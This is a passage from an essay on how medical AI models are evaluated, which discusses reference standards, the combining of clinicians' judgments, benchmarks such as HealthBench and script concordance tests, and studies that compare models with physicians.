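| PMY MedLlama | 75% | 36% | 45% | 9% |
| GPT-4 | 71% | 28% | 29% | 26% |
| Llama 3 | 54% | 48% | 56% | 39% |
| Orpomed | 49% | 24% | 38% | 11% |

Comparing the last two columns is fairer than comparing the third and fourth, because the third already includes the patients in the fourth. The researchers compare the third and fourth, see little improvement, and conclude that a right answer on MedQA does little to predict how a model will do with real patients. The last two columns give a more favourable result for the exam. When PMY MedLlama got a question right, it was about five times as likely to get the matching patients right as when it got the question wrong. For GPT-4, the exam answer made almost no difference.

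MedQA did much worse at ranking the models. The rank correlation between the seven models' exam scores and their results on real patients is about zero. Seven models is a small sample, and GPT-4's low score on the real notes may be because it often gave no answer. Still, a hospital choosing between GPT-4 and Llama 3 by exam score would have picked the one that did worse on its patients.

For the real patients, the study counted a model's answer as right if it named the drug or diagnosis that the treating doctor had written down, so "accuracy" here means agreement with one clinician per patient. Some of the apparent failures may be reasonable alternatives, particularly for drugs. The study therefore checks the exam against a single-expert standard, with the problems that brings, although the exam's makers went to great lengths to avoid one.

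The paper proposes that researchers keep using benchmarks but favour those that hold up in the most hospitals. Each hospital would run this kind of check on its own records and publish only the results. Some critics would rather measure a model's effect on clinical decisions or test it in simulated conversations. The paper argues that most researchers have no health system in which to try out a model, and that a simulation is just another constructed test. Bean and colleagues' results with simulated patients support the second point.

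A fixed exam also has a practical advantage over Dr A. Anyone can give every new model the same questions and mark the answers by the same key, while she would need weeks to work through each release and might change her mind between releases. But an exam can only compare models if their scores differ. In *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models*, four leading models of 2025 answered 793 questions from Japan's national medical exam. The best, Gemini 2.5 Pro, got about 22 wrong and the worst, Grok-4, about 35, and none of the differences between models was significant.

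In *Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Prem, Kuppa and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark that researchers can regenerate with new questions and tested six frontier models on it. Fresh questions make memorised answers less useful, and harder ones can spread the scores out again. But each new version would need its own check against real patients, because the new questions may not predict well even if the old ones did.

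## Benchmarks that combine many clinicians' judgments

An exam board drops a question if experts cannot agree on its answer. Many newer benchmarks keep such questions and ask several clinicians about each one. The designers need a rule for combining their opinions into a standard, and two reasonable rules can produce different standards from the same opinions.

### Four ways to combine opinions

Majority vote, the simplest rule, works well if each doctor is right more often than not and the doctors' mistakes are independent. If three doctors are each right on 80% of yes-or-no cases, their majority is right on about 90% (0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896). A majority of five such doctors is right on about 94%.

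Combining doctors' judgments helps less when the doctors share mistakes. Suppose every doctor gets the same 15% of cases wrong, perhaps because they all learned from the same outdated textbook, and each independently gets 94% of the rest right. Each doctor is still right on 80% of cases overall, but a majority of three is right on only 84%, and no panel, however large, can do better than 85%.

In adjudication, the doctors answer separately and then discuss the cases on which they differ. Discussion, unlike a vote, can bring out a fact that only one of them noticed. This method assumes that the doctors will follow the best argument rather than the most senior colleague. A mistake they all make usually enters the standard, because they don't discuss cases on which they agreed. Some panels skip the separate answers. In *Large Language Models in Multidisciplinary Decision-Making for Hepatopancreatobiliary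 Oncology* (Jo, Chong and colleagues, 2026), three surgeons together classified how operable 107 patients' tumours were. They never answered separately, so nobody can calculate how much they would have disagreed.

In 1979 the statisticians Philip Dawid and Allan Skene published a method that gives reliable raters more weight without needing an answer key:

1. Take the majority answer to each case as a first guess at the truth.
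2. Use that guess to estimate how often each doctor makes each kind of mistake.
3. Recalculate the probability of each answer to each case, giving more weight to the doctors who seem more reliable.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing.

In the simplest version, a doctor with estimated accuracy $p$ gets a weight of $\ln\frac{p}{1-p}$. A doctor who is right 90% of the time gets a weight of 2.20, and one who is right 60% of the time gets 0.41, so one doctor at 90% outvotes two at 60%.

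This method also assumes that clinicians make mistakes independently, and it can fail badly when they don't. Suppose Dr C is right on all of 100 yes-or-no cases. Dr A and Dr B trained at the same hospital and share a bad habit, so each is right on only 75, but they agree with each other on 96. Because the method treats agreement as a sign of reliability, it estimates that Dr A and Dr B are each right 98% of the time and Dr C 76% of the time, and it adopts their answer on the 23 cases they both get wrong. A majority vote would get the same 23 cases wrong, but it wouldn't rate Dr C as the least accurate of the three.

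The remaining option is to keep the whole spread of answers. *Alignment Between Large Language Models and Consensus in Endoscopic Spinal Disc Surgery* (İyigün, Yurdakul and colleagues, 2026) compared three models with a panel of 77 spine surgeons. The surgeons had voted over several rounds on what research reports about keyhole disc surgery should always include. The models' ratings of 166 items tended to rise with the share of surgeons who endorsed them (rank correlations of 0.57 to 0.71). But the models approved of nearly everything. All three endorsed 31 items that fewer than half of the surgeons wanted, and only one item clearly showed the opposite pattern.

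Sorting the votes into "strong agreement", "moderate agreement" and "no consensus" hides most of this. With these categories, the models match the surgeons on 51% or 52% of the items, while a program that approved every item would match them on 49%. Keeping the percentages preserves a record of who dissented, but it doesn't correct a mistake that most of the surgeons share. İyigün and colleagues treat the votes as a record of expert opinion and don't count a model's departure from them as an error.

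### Script concordance tests

For decades, medical schools have used the spread of expert answers to score the script concordance test. The test-taker reads a short case with a possible diagnosis or plan, learns one new fact, and rates how it affects that diagnosis or plan, typically on a five-point scale from "much less likely" to "much more likely". A panel of experts has already answered the same question. The credit for an answer is the number of panellists who chose it divided by the number who chose the most popular answer.

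For the man with chest pain, the diagnosis might be a heart attack, and the new fact might be that the pain gets worse when he presses on his chest. Suppose 9 of 15 panellists say this makes a heart attack less likely, 5 say it changes nothing and 1 says it makes a heart attack much less likely. Those answers score 1, 5/9 (0.56) and 1/9 (0.11) respectively. If one of the five who said it changes nothing had set the standard alone, the majority's answer would have scored 0.

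The panellists' own average on this question is 0.79, which is short of full marks, so a score of 70% here means something quite different from 70% on a licensing exam.

McCoy and colleagues built the largest test of language models of this kind and published it in *NEJM AI* in 2025. Their preprint, *Do Language Models Think Like Doctors?*, describes 750 questions from ten collections, nine of them previously unreleased, and compares the models with 1,070 medical students, 193 residents and 300 attending physicians (fully qualified doctors). According to PcMED Project's *Do LLMs Reason as Well as Attending Physicians?*, a summary of the published version, OpenAI's o3 did best of ten models with 67.8%. GPT-4o scored 63.9%, DeepSeek R1 55.5% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 52.1%. Models matched or beat the students on several collections, but none of these models, which are all now old, reached the level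 of senior residents or attending physicians.

Models trained to reason chose the ends of the scale too often and rarely said that a new fact changed nothing. The summary suggests that training a model to think step by step may make it less flexible when the evidence is uncertain. That can't be the whole explanation, since o3 was trained this way and scored highest.

Some of the gap may come from the scoring, which critics say can reward people for avoiding extreme answers. Here is an invented example with two questions and 15 panellists:

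| | "No change" | "More likely" | "Much more likely" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong new evidence | 1 | 6 | 8 |
| Weak new evidence | 5 | 8 | 2 |

Someone who answers "more likely" to both questions earns 0.75 and 1, an average of 0.88. Someone who answers "much more likely" to both earns 1 and 0.25, an average of 0.63. Neither has distinguished the strong evidence from the weak, but the cautious one scores 0.25 higher. A model could therefore raise its score without reasoning any better if it were told never to use the ends of the scale.

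If the panels are right, overreacting to new facts is still a fault, because a doctor who treats a weak clue as decisive will stop looking for other causes. Researchers could separate the two explanations by merging each extreme answer on the scale with the one next to it and rescoring the models and the doctors. If the models still scored lower than the doctors, their tendency to choose extreme answers would not be the only reason.

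### HealthBench

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, uses rubrics instead of votes. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and the model under test writes the next reply in each. Another language model then checks the reply against a list of criteria that physicians wrote. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), a survey, reports that 262 physicians from 60 countries were involved.

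That total is a poor guide to how many people's judgment any one criterion reflects. To test the automatic grader, physicians also judged whether replies met 34 "consensus" criteria that recur across many conversations. Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 of these judgments in *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*. Usually two physicians judged each item, and never more than five. They disagreed on 22.5% of the items. They passed 77% of replies overall, so two physicians who passed that share at random would have disagreed on about 35%. This makes kappa a little under 0.4.

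The physician's identity accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, so the disagreement did not come from a few unusually harsh or lenient physicians. The criterion accounted for 15.8%, and the rest depended on the particular case. The odds of disagreement were 2.55 times as high when a conversation left out context or used ambiguous wording, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Supplying the missing facts should therefore help, as it would have helped MYCIN's reviewers, but only a little, because missing context and ambiguous wording explained just 3% of the variation in disagreement.

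Critics also object that HealthBench relies on expert opinion instead of guidelines and trial evidence. *GAPS* (2025), which describes a rival benchmark, argues that people wrote and weighted HealthBench's criteria without a clear rationale or any formal link to the medical evidence hierarchy, which ranks good trials above opinion. GAPS instead generates rubrics automatically from published guidelines.

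Combining many clinicians' judgments wouldn't satisfy Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*. They compare medical AI with medicine before the 1990s, when too many decisions rested on individual experts' opinions. They see guidelines as a human summary of the evidence too, and want researchers to train and test models on what happened to patients after treatment. They argue that when human opinion defines the truth, it becomes hard even to recognise a model that is better than any expert.

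The objection is strongest for choices between treatments that researchers have compared in trials, and weaker for much of what HealthBench covers, such as whether a reply should have asked another question first. Borgohain and Mariathas had three language models sort the criteria, and the models classed about 70% as requiring a value judgment rather than a check of facts or procedure. Trials will not settle most of these, but that makes the values of the two or three physicians behind each criterion matter a great deal.

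### ClinConsensus and CounselBench

*ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) is a Chinese benchmark with a similar design. A group of 141 physicians prepared its 2,500 cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria. A second physician reviewed each case, and senior clinicians audited about a fifth, so for most cases the "consensus" is between two people.

Other physicians then wrote their own answers to 285 of the cases. These answers met an average of 10.2 of the 30 criteria. Zheng and colleagues based their threshold on this average, so a reply gets no credit until it meets ten criteria. A reply that meets 12 scores 3 out of a possible 21.

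The 11 models they tested met between 40% and 52% of the criteria, compared with the physicians' 34%. Physicians marked the human answers and GPT-5.1 marked the models', so the figures aren't strictly comparable. However, GPT-5.1 passed fewer replies than a judge trained on physicians' decisions, and the researchers had already removed the cases on which three earlier models did well. The models therefore probably do cover more of the criteria. That doesn't necessarily make their answers better, because doctors who meet only a third of one another's criteria may simply be writing answers too short to score well on the rubrics.

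In *CounselBench*, Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) took 100 questions from a public advice forum and compared a therapist's answer from the forum with answers from three models, all now old. They recruited 100 mental health professionals, and five of them rated each answer directly. The raters agreed well, with reliability between 0.72 and 0.83. They gave Llama 3.3 an average of 4.29 out of 5 for overall quality and the therapists 2.60, although Li and colleagues had picked the therapist's answer with the most upvotes for each question. The forum's users and the professionals evidently liked different things, so the choice of panel mattered here as well. When language models did the rating, they scored the models' answers too highly and missed safety problems that the professionals had flagged.

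### One set of systems, three tests

A June 2026 study in *Nature Medicine* compared three general models with two products for clinicians, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. OpenEvidence is a free search tool that answers from medical journals, and UpToDate Expert AI is part of a widely used medical reference work. The study evaluated all five systems using an exam, a rubric benchmark and a panel of clinicians.

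The first version of *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks* (Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) used only 500 MedQA exam questions and 500 HealthBench conversations, and an OpenAI model marked the answers. The journal's reviewers objected, so the researchers added 100 real queries that clinicians had typed into an in-house GPT system at NYU Langone, a New York hospital group. According to the published *Peer Review File*, twelve physicians rated the answers to these queries, three to each answer, without knowing which system had written them. They scored correctness, completeness, safety and clarity from 1 to 4. The exam and HealthBench figures below come from EMARKETER's *GPT, Gemini, and Claude surpass medical AI tools in physician tests*.

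| System | Exam questions | HealthBench | Real queries (1 to 4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97.4% | 79.3% | 3.62 |
| GPT-5.2 | Above 89.6% | 88.0% | 3.54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Above 89.6% | 77.0% | 3.52 |
| OpenEvidence | 89.6% | 62.6% | 3.24 |
| UpToDate Expert AI | 88.4% | 61.3% | 3.17 |

The general models did better than the specialised tools on all three tests, but the best general model varied. Gemini led on the exam and the real queries, while GPT-5.2 led by almost nine points on the benchmark that its own maker had built. On the real queries, the differences among the three general models were not statistically significant. Google's free AI Overview, which the physicians also rated, scored 3.27, about the same as the two specialised tools.

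The twelve physicians agreed poorly about individual answers, with a chance-corrected agreement of 0.10 to 0.20, but every one of them ranked the general models above the specialised tools. Both can be true because each physician gave about 150 ratings, or 25 per system, and averaging them removes most of the random differences but keeps a preference that all twelve share. In *Generalist Versus Specialist*, Spichak (2026) reports that Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher outside the study, was not surprised that clinicians had a better experience with the general models, and that she thinks this kind of rating favours more fluent and conversational systems.

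The study attributed OpenEvidence's weakness to communication rather than knowledge, because its lowest score was for clarity (2.84). The physicians' optional notes on low-scoring answers only partly support this. Physicians described 13 of OpenEvidence's answers as disorganised, but they also described 15 as incomplete and 12 as leaving out something important for safety, more than for any of the general models. Formal flags for harmful content did not differ significantly between systems.

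### The dispute over the benchmarks

OpenEvidence demanded a retraction and an apology. It said that the general models had seen the public test questions in training, a contamination problem that also affects licensing exams. Kucharski's *Benchmark bickering* reports an example OpenEvidence gave, in which its answer scored 20% lower on a HealthBench rubric for lacking a particular email header. OpenEvidence also accused the researchers of an undisclosed conflict of interest, saying it had refused their request for access to its system to power a rival tool. Eric Oermann, the senior researcher, told Spichak that the team stood by its results and had disclosed relevant interests. The 2025 version discloses that he consults for Google, which makes Gemini. UpToDate objected to the small sample and the lack of a rigorous clinical reference standard.

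One of the journal's reviewers had complained of circularity, because an OpenAI model was grading an OpenAI benchmark on which another OpenAI model came first. The researchers replaced the single grader with a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. These were the three general models under test, so the vote would not remove any bias they shared toward answers like their own. The new grading also seems to have changed the scores a lot. On HealthBench, UpToDate fell from 75.2% to 61.3% and OpenEvidence from 74.3% to 62.6%, although the researchers apparently reused the answers they had collected from both tools in 2025.

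None of this affects the 100 private queries, which are the best evidence in the study. The authors now describe HealthBench as supplementary. But a second study of real queries, *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), found the opposite result.

| | *Nature Medicine* study | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Source of queries | A hospital's GPT system | OpenEvidence |
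| Number of queries | 100 | 620 |
| Judges | 12 physicians | 149 physicians, matched to the query's specialty |
| Task | Score each answer separately | Choose the better of two answers |
| Best rated | General models | OpenEvidence |

On accuracy, OpenEvidence's win rate was 25 percentage points higher than its loss rate. GPT-5.5's win rate was 21 points lower than its loss rate, and Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro won about as often as they lost. In each study, the winner was the kind of system the clinicians had chosen to ask. People may take different questions to each tool. Adam Rodman, who directs AI programmes at a research and education centre, told Spichak that he looks up drug doses in OpenEvidence but takes tricky cases to a general model.

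Feng and colleagues also used 187 HealthBench questions, and OpenEvidence won on those too, by 14 points on accuracy. It had come fourth out of five on HealthBench in the *Nature Medicine* study. Both studies drew on the same benchmark, so the source of the queries can't fully explain the reversal. It probably has more to do with who judged the answers and how, or with newer versions of the systems.

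OpenEvidence recruited and paid the physicians for Feng and colleagues' study, although the researchers have no ties to the company. It emailed 12,000 physicians, and 149 (1.2%) completed the evaluation. About half of those 149 already had OpenEvidence accounts, and OpenEvidence's lead was smaller among the rest.

By the next month there was another winner, Doximity's assistant. It came first on NOHARM, a benchmark with 1,100 clinical cases and about 13,000 physician annotations, as Lazarus (2026) reports in *A new medical AI study found the same flaw in OpenEvidence, OpenAI*. OpenEvidence's chief executive objected that Doximity had been allowed a retest. In September, TechTarget reported that a new OpenEvidence model had answered all 660 questions on a version of MedQA correctly and had also beaten three rivals on NOHARM. The rivals all scored above 99% on MedQA, so the exam no longer distinguishes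 these systems.

I would not choose a tool for a hospital on any of these rankings alone. A hospital could learn more by collecting a few hundred questions that its own clinicians had typed into any tool, and having specialists compare the tools' answers blind.

### One hospital's tumour board

Cancer doctors already make many decisions at tumour boards, where surgeons, oncologists, radiologists and other specialists discuss each patient and agree on a treatment. A board's decisions are limited as a reference standard because its members usually work at the same hospital, see the same patients and follow the same local protocols.

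The 107 patients in Jo and colleagues' study had cancers of the liver, bile ducts or pancreas, and a tumour board at one South Korean hospital had decided on their treatment. Four models chose from the same five options. On their first try, they matched the board for 48.6% to 72.9% of patients. The board had chosen chemotherapy for 77 of the 107, so a program that recommended chemotherapy for everyone would have matched it 72% of the time, almost as often as the best model. (That model, GPT-4o, did distinguish between patients to some extent, with a kappa of 0.43.)

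The researchers ran each model on every case four times. Scoring each model on its most common answer raised Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 48.6% to 66.3% and moved Gemini 3 Pro from third place to first. The ranking therefore depended on how the researchers combined each model's answers, even when the board's answers were accepted as correct.

Jo and colleagues cite earlier studies in which several tumour boards reviewed pancreatic cancer cases and differed notably on which tumours surgeons could remove and what treatment to give. In their own study, all four models disagreed with the board on 17 patients, and such disagreement was much more likely for pancreatic tumours. A second hospital's board might have agreed with the models on some of those 17. With only one board, nobody can tell the models' mistakes from the hospital's habits, which is the same problem as having only Dr A.

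Raters from other hospitals don't remove local bias if they judge models against one tumour board's decisions. *Clinical evaluation of large language model recommendations in melanoma* (Babic, Umihanic and colleagues, 2026) used the decisions of a board in Tuzla, Bosnia and Herzegovina, for 151 patients with skin cancer. To reduce local bias, three of the four oncologists who rated the models came from other hospitals, but they rated how closely each model's plan matched the Tuzla board's decision.

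The models in that study had American and European guidelines, while hospitals in poorer countries often can't get the newer drugs for every patient who qualifies. If a model recommends a drug the hospital can't supply, it follows the guideline but disagrees with the board, though the board's plan may still be the best available to that patient. The oncologists rated agreement with the guidelines separately, which makes such cases easier to spot. ChatGPT-5 Thinking came first on both measures.

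### When the panel overrules the right expert

The main objection to any panel is that it can outvote the one member who is right. In the MYCIN study, the three top-rated doctors would have outvoted a colleague who treated the tuberculous meningitis.

How often the majority outvotes an expert who is right depends on how much better the best expert is than the others. If three doctors are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, a lone dissenter is right in only one split case in five, so following the majority is sensible. If instead one doctor is right 90% of the time and the other two 60%, the best doctor is right in four out of five cases where she disagrees with both colleagues. The majority is then right on 79% of all cases, compared with 90% for the best doctor alone.

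For three doctors with independent mistakes, there is a simple condition. If the best is right with probability $p$ and each of the others with probability $q$, the majority beats the best doctor only when

$$\frac{q}{1-q} > \sqrt{\frac{p}{1-p}}$$

Suppose three doctors make errors independently and decide by majority vote. If the best doctor is right 90% of the time, the other two must each be right more than 75% of the time for the vote to be more accurate than she is alone. If she is right 80% of the time, they must each be right more than about 67% of the time.

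In 2016, Kurvers and colleagues pooled radiologists' diagnoses from mammograms and dermatologists' diagnoses of skin lesions. The pooled diagnoses were more accurate than those of the best doctor in the group when the doctors were about equally accurate, but not when their accuracy differed too much.

Pooling did not improve the language models' judgments either. Feng and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 rank the systems, and compared each ranking with the physicians'. The correlation with the physicians averaged 0.47 for Gemini, 0.27 for Claude and −0.20 for GPT-5.5, which was strongly biased toward its own answers. Combining the three gave −0.07, much worse than Gemini alone. These correlations are rough because there were only four systems to rank, but adding a badly biased judge to a small panel can clearly make the result worse.

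The researchers could pick out Gemini only because they had the physicians' rankings to compare it with. A benchmark designer with no outcomes usually can't tell which panellist is best, and Burgman and colleagues found that reputation is a poor guide, so a panel of similarly qualified doctors from different hospitals is a safer choice than any one of them. If some cases have confirmed diagnoses, the designer can test the panellists on those first and give the better ones more weight on the rest. Publishing each panellist's answers also helps, because others can then rescore the models if a patient's follow-up shows that the dissenter was right.

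## Comparing models with individual clinicians on cases with a known answer

When a later test or the course of an illness shows what a patient had, researchers can score both Dr A and the model against that diagnosis instead of treating her answers as correct. The model can then score higher than she does.

Suppose she and a model each decide whether 100 patients with chest pain are having a heart attack, and later tests settle the matter.

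| | Model right | Model wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Dr A right | 75 | 5 |
| Dr A wrong | 15 | 5 |

The model is right for 90 patients and Dr A for 80. If her answers had been the standard, the model would have scored only 80.

Only the 20 patients on whom they differ affect the comparison. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 15 to 5 would occur about 4% of the time, so this is fairly good evidence that the model is better than Dr A on patients like these. (Statisticians call this calculation McNemar's test.)

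INTERNIST-1's developers already used this design in 1982, and the MYCIN team did something similar when they checked whether each prescription covered the organism the laboratory found.

### The emergency department study in *Science*

*Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2026) reports five tests on written cases and an experiment with 76 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. In the experiment, two attending physicians in internal medicine and two OpenAI models, o1 and GPT-4o, worked from each patient's record as it stood at three points: when a nurse first assessed the patient (triage), after the emergency doctor's examination, and on admission to a ward or intensive care. For each point, they listed up to five possible diagnoses.

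Two other attending physicians scored the lists from 0 to 5 without being told who had written them. The table shows how many lists scored 4 or 5, meaning they included the exact diagnosis or something very close.

| | Triage | After the emergency doctor's examination | On admission |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 51 (67.1%) | 55 (72.4%) | 62 (81.6%) |
| Physician 1 | 42 (55.3%) | 47 (61.8%) | 60 (78.9%) |
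| Physician 2 | 38 (50.0%) | 40 (52.6%) | 53 (69.7%) |

The model came first at every stage, and the researchers found significant differences at the first two. They describe its lead as widest at triage, where the least information is available. That is true against Physician 1, whom it beat by nine patients at triage and two on admission, but its lead over Physician 2 was slightly wider at the second stage (15 patients) than at triage (13). The model dates from 2024, so current models would probably do better.

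The model and the two physicians worked from other people's notes and never saw the patients, so they lacked much of what a doctor normally uses, such as how distressed someone looks. According to the methods in the first version, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024), the admission notes included the treating doctor's own assessment and plan. By then everyone had another doctor's opinion to start from, which may be partly why the gap narrowed.

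All the patients had been admitted to general medicine or intensive care, so the experiment can't show whether the model would have sent the wrong people home. The ten emergency physicians disagreed about that same decision for the man with chest pain.

### How well the blinding worked

Software reduced every answer to a plain ranked list and spelled out abbreviations so that style would not reveal who wrote each answer. The graders tried to guess the source of each list. One answered "can't tell" for 83.6% of the lists and guessed correctly for 15.2%. The other answered "can't tell" for 94.4% and guessed correctly for 3.1%. Brodeur and colleagues conclude that the blinding succeeded.

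The blinding clearly worked for the second grader. If the percentages are of all the lists, the first grader offered a guess on only 16.4% of them but was right about 93% of the time, so roughly one list in seven still revealed its source. That leaves some room for bias, although the two graders had to agree on a final score.

### Where expert opinion comes back in

The "known answer" in this study also came from doctors. According to the first version, the two graders, Zahir Kanjee and Adam Rodman, had earlier read each patient's full record, including follow-up visits. They decided on the final diagnosis separately, then resolved any differences in person. Both co-wrote the study. They had much more information than Dr A would have in the emergency department, but their answer still depended on which tests the treating doctors had ordered, so a disease that nobody looked for might not appear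 in the record.

Grading requires judgment too. If the final diagnosis is pneumonia with heart failure, a grader has to decide whether a list that mentions only pneumonia is "very close". The two graders gave the same score to 54% of the lists, with a kappa of 0.51, and discussed the rest.

Subjective grading is a milder problem than using one expert's answers as the standard. A strict grader who doesn't know who gave each answer lowers everyone's marks, which usually doesn't change the ranking. The ranking would change if one model or clinician habitually named broad categories of disease and the graders marked those answers generously.

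### Whether two doctors can stand for the profession

On admission, the model correctly diagnosed two more patients than Physician 1, who correctly diagnosed seven more than Physician 2. The gap between the two physicians was larger than the model's lead over Physician 1, so a study with only one of them would have shown the model ahead by either two patients or nine, depending on which physician it included.

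If the two physicians were a random sample of attending physicians, their triage scores of 55.3% and 50.0% would give a 95% confidence interval of roughly 19% to 86% for the average attending physician's score. Everyone would expect a narrower range, but that expectation comes from outside the study, because two people are too few to show how much doctors vary. Testing the same two on more patients would not solve this problem. The experiment is good evidence that o1 outperformed these two doctors at reading these records, but much weaker evidence about doctors in general.

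Brodeur and colleagues compared the model with internists, but emergency doctors and nurses make most triage decisions. Those decisions are mostly about urgency, immediate treatment and where the patient should go, which is partly why the researchers call the experiment a proof of concept.

### Microsoft's system and the doctors without books

Microsoft's AI Diagnostic Orchestrator, described in a paper *Science* published in October 2026, starts with little information and has to gather the rest itself by asking questions and ordering tests one step at a time. The version in the paper runs on OpenAI's GPT-5 and simulates a panel of physicians who challenge one another's conclusions.

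The news report *Microsoft claims new AI diagnosis tool up to 4 times more accurate* (2026) gives the tool's accuracy as 83.2% on 304 *New England Journal of Medicine* case conferences and 80.3% on 325 emergency admissions. Generalist physicians scored 36.1% on the case conferences and 46.8% on the emergency admissions. Dr. CaBot's developers drew on the same series of case conferences.

The "4 times" in the headline compares the system with doctors who had no reference works and scored 22% on the conference cases. *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (Lapid, 2026) reports that doctors who could use textbooks and the internet scored 36.1%. Letting doctors look things up lowers the ratio from almost four to 2.3.

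Access to colleagues might reduce the gap further. In the 2025 version of the study, which Medical Economics covered, 21 American and British physicians worked without textbooks, colleagues or AI tools and averaged 20%. A generalist with a puzzling case would normally ask a specialist, the kind of help the software's simulated panel imitates. The discussants in the INTERNIST-1 test made 81% of the diagnoses on cases from the same journal series. They had the whole case in front of them and time to prepare, so the figures aren't directly comparable, but doctors can plainly do better than 36% on such cases.

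The journal's cases are published, so a model may have been trained on some of them. When Brodeur and colleagues checked an earlier OpenAI model for this problem, its answers included the right diagnosis for 79.8% of cases from before its training cutoff and 73.5% of later ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Contamination is less of a worry on the emergency cases, and the system still has a large lead there, at 33 points. Microsoft's researchers also found that its investigations cost less than the doctors'. This matters because a program could improve its accuracy by ordering every available test.

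### MIRA and the gaps in a hospital record

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents*, published in *Nature* in 2026, describes MIRA, a system from Jakob Nikolas Kather's group in Dresden. MIRA questions a simulated patient, requests examinations and tests, prescribes drugs, orders procedures and admits the patient with a diagnosis. The researchers compared it with four board-certified physicians and with a second group of doctors of mixed seniority.

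The 574 cases come from real hospital records, which creates a problem that written vignettes don't have. If MIRA or a physician requests a scan that the original doctors never ordered, the simulation has no result to return and reports that the test could not be performed. A model or physician with a better plan than the original doctors may therefore get less information than one who repeats their choices.

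The researchers recognise that several routes can lead to the same correct diagnosis, and that the recorded route sometimes reflected a hospital's standard blood panel or whichever scanner was free. So they had physicians work through the cases again under the same restrictions as MIRA, which makes the comparison fairer because both sides are handicapped. The new physicians still lacked some of what the original doctors had, including anything those doctors noticed at the bedside but didn't write down.

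Some of the measures use the original doctors' decisions as the standard. MIRA and the physicians earn credit for choosing the laboratory tests and scans that appear in the record, so their choice of tests is held to something close to a single-expert standard, even though the diagnosis has a confirmed answer. The researchers separately score whether treatment followed guidelines.

The patients all had one of eight conditions, and 277 of the 574 had appendicitis or an inflamed gallbladder. Even a perfect score would therefore show little about performance on the many other problems that bring people to hospital. These patients came from MIMIC-IV, a research database of patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, and so did Microsoft's emergency cases. This means three of the most prominent comparisons of 2026 depend on the patients and record-keeping of one Boston hospital.

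### Eight doctors and 150 invented patients in Poland

When a patient is invented, the case writer chooses the disease and can supply any missing test result. In *Performance of Clinical AI System and Physicians and Frontier Language Models*, Nkansah, Plotnitskaya and colleagues (2026) used 150 such patients to compare Doctorina, a commercial product for patients, with four general models and eight physicians. Each system and physician interviewed a simulated patient in Polish by text, then gave a diagnosis and a plan.

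| | First diagnosis matched | Choice of tests (0 to 100) | Initial treatment (0 to 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorina | 82.0% | 89.4 | 83.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 78.7% | 86.4 | 82.4 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 74.0% | 90.3 | 86.6 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 70.7% | 80.5 | 73.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 66.7% | 72.1 | 62.9 |
| Physicians | 57.0% | 66.9 | 61.2 |

The physicians were five specialists and three second-year residents in family or internal medicine. They spent about six hours in one room in Warsaw on 30 cases each, or about 12 minutes per patient, and could not consult reference works or colleagues. In practice, a family doctor who is unsure can usually look something up or ask the patient to come back in a week.

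Doctorina's lead over the eight individual physicians ranged from 2 cases in 30 to 14. Some of that spread is luck, but it shows how much the result of a one-doctor study would have depended on the choice of doctor. The published 95% confidence interval for the average lead, 17.7 to 32.7 percentage points, accounts for variation between cases but not between doctors. Treating the eight physicians as a sample of the profession would widen it to roughly 13 to 37, judging by the spread in their results. They also weren't a random sample, because the researchers recruited them through professional contacts.

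The results also call for caution because six of the nine authors list the company behind Doctorina as their affiliation, the reviewers could see whether an answer came from a doctor or the product, and the head of development decided which two of four test runs were eligible. The second eligible run gave almost the same lead in diagnosis, 23.7 points. All four rival models also did better than the physicians, and the company had no obvious reason to favor them. It is therefore easier to believe that good models beat these doctors under these conditions than that Doctorina was the best model.

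The reference answers are less certain than they look, because an author can decide that a patient has one disease and still write symptoms that fit another equally well. Three clinicians had to approve each answer, which makes it closer to a panel standard than to a confirmed diagnosis. In eight cases all five AI systems missed the chosen diagnosis, and in seven of those every physician who saw the case missed it too. Nkansah and colleagues list an ambiguous reference answer among the possible reasons. With a real patient, follow-up might show which diagnosis was correct.

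### Competing without a known answer

*Benchmarking large language models and clinicians using locally generated primary healthcare vignettes* (Mwaniki, Musau and colleagues, 2026) used physicians' ratings to judge answers, rather than comparing them with a correct diagnosis. The study took 507 cases that Kenyan nurses had written from their own work and collected advice on each from a Kenyan doctor and from five models from 2025. Six family physicians, working in pairs, rated the answers from 1 to 5 without knowing their source.

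The models did better than the doctors on nine of the eleven measures. For expert knowledge, the doctors averaged 2.76 and the models between 4.25 and 4.73. The doctors' lowest average, 2.58, was for leaving out critical information, where the models scored between 4.16 and 4.68.

This study had 51 doctors, far more than the Boston or Warsaw comparisons, but 27 of them had less than a year's experience. Mwaniki and colleagues chose them because early-career doctors often supervise nurses in Kenya's public clinics, which makes them a realistic comparison for that job. They can't represent experienced Kenyan doctors, such as the six who did the rating.

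The doctors also wrote their answers by hand in a workshop, taking 10 to 15 minutes per case, which encourages short answers. The models had instructions to answer as a professor of primary healthcare. Even so, the raters saw about as little unnecessary material in the models' answers as in the doctors', so padding alone does not explain the models' good scores.

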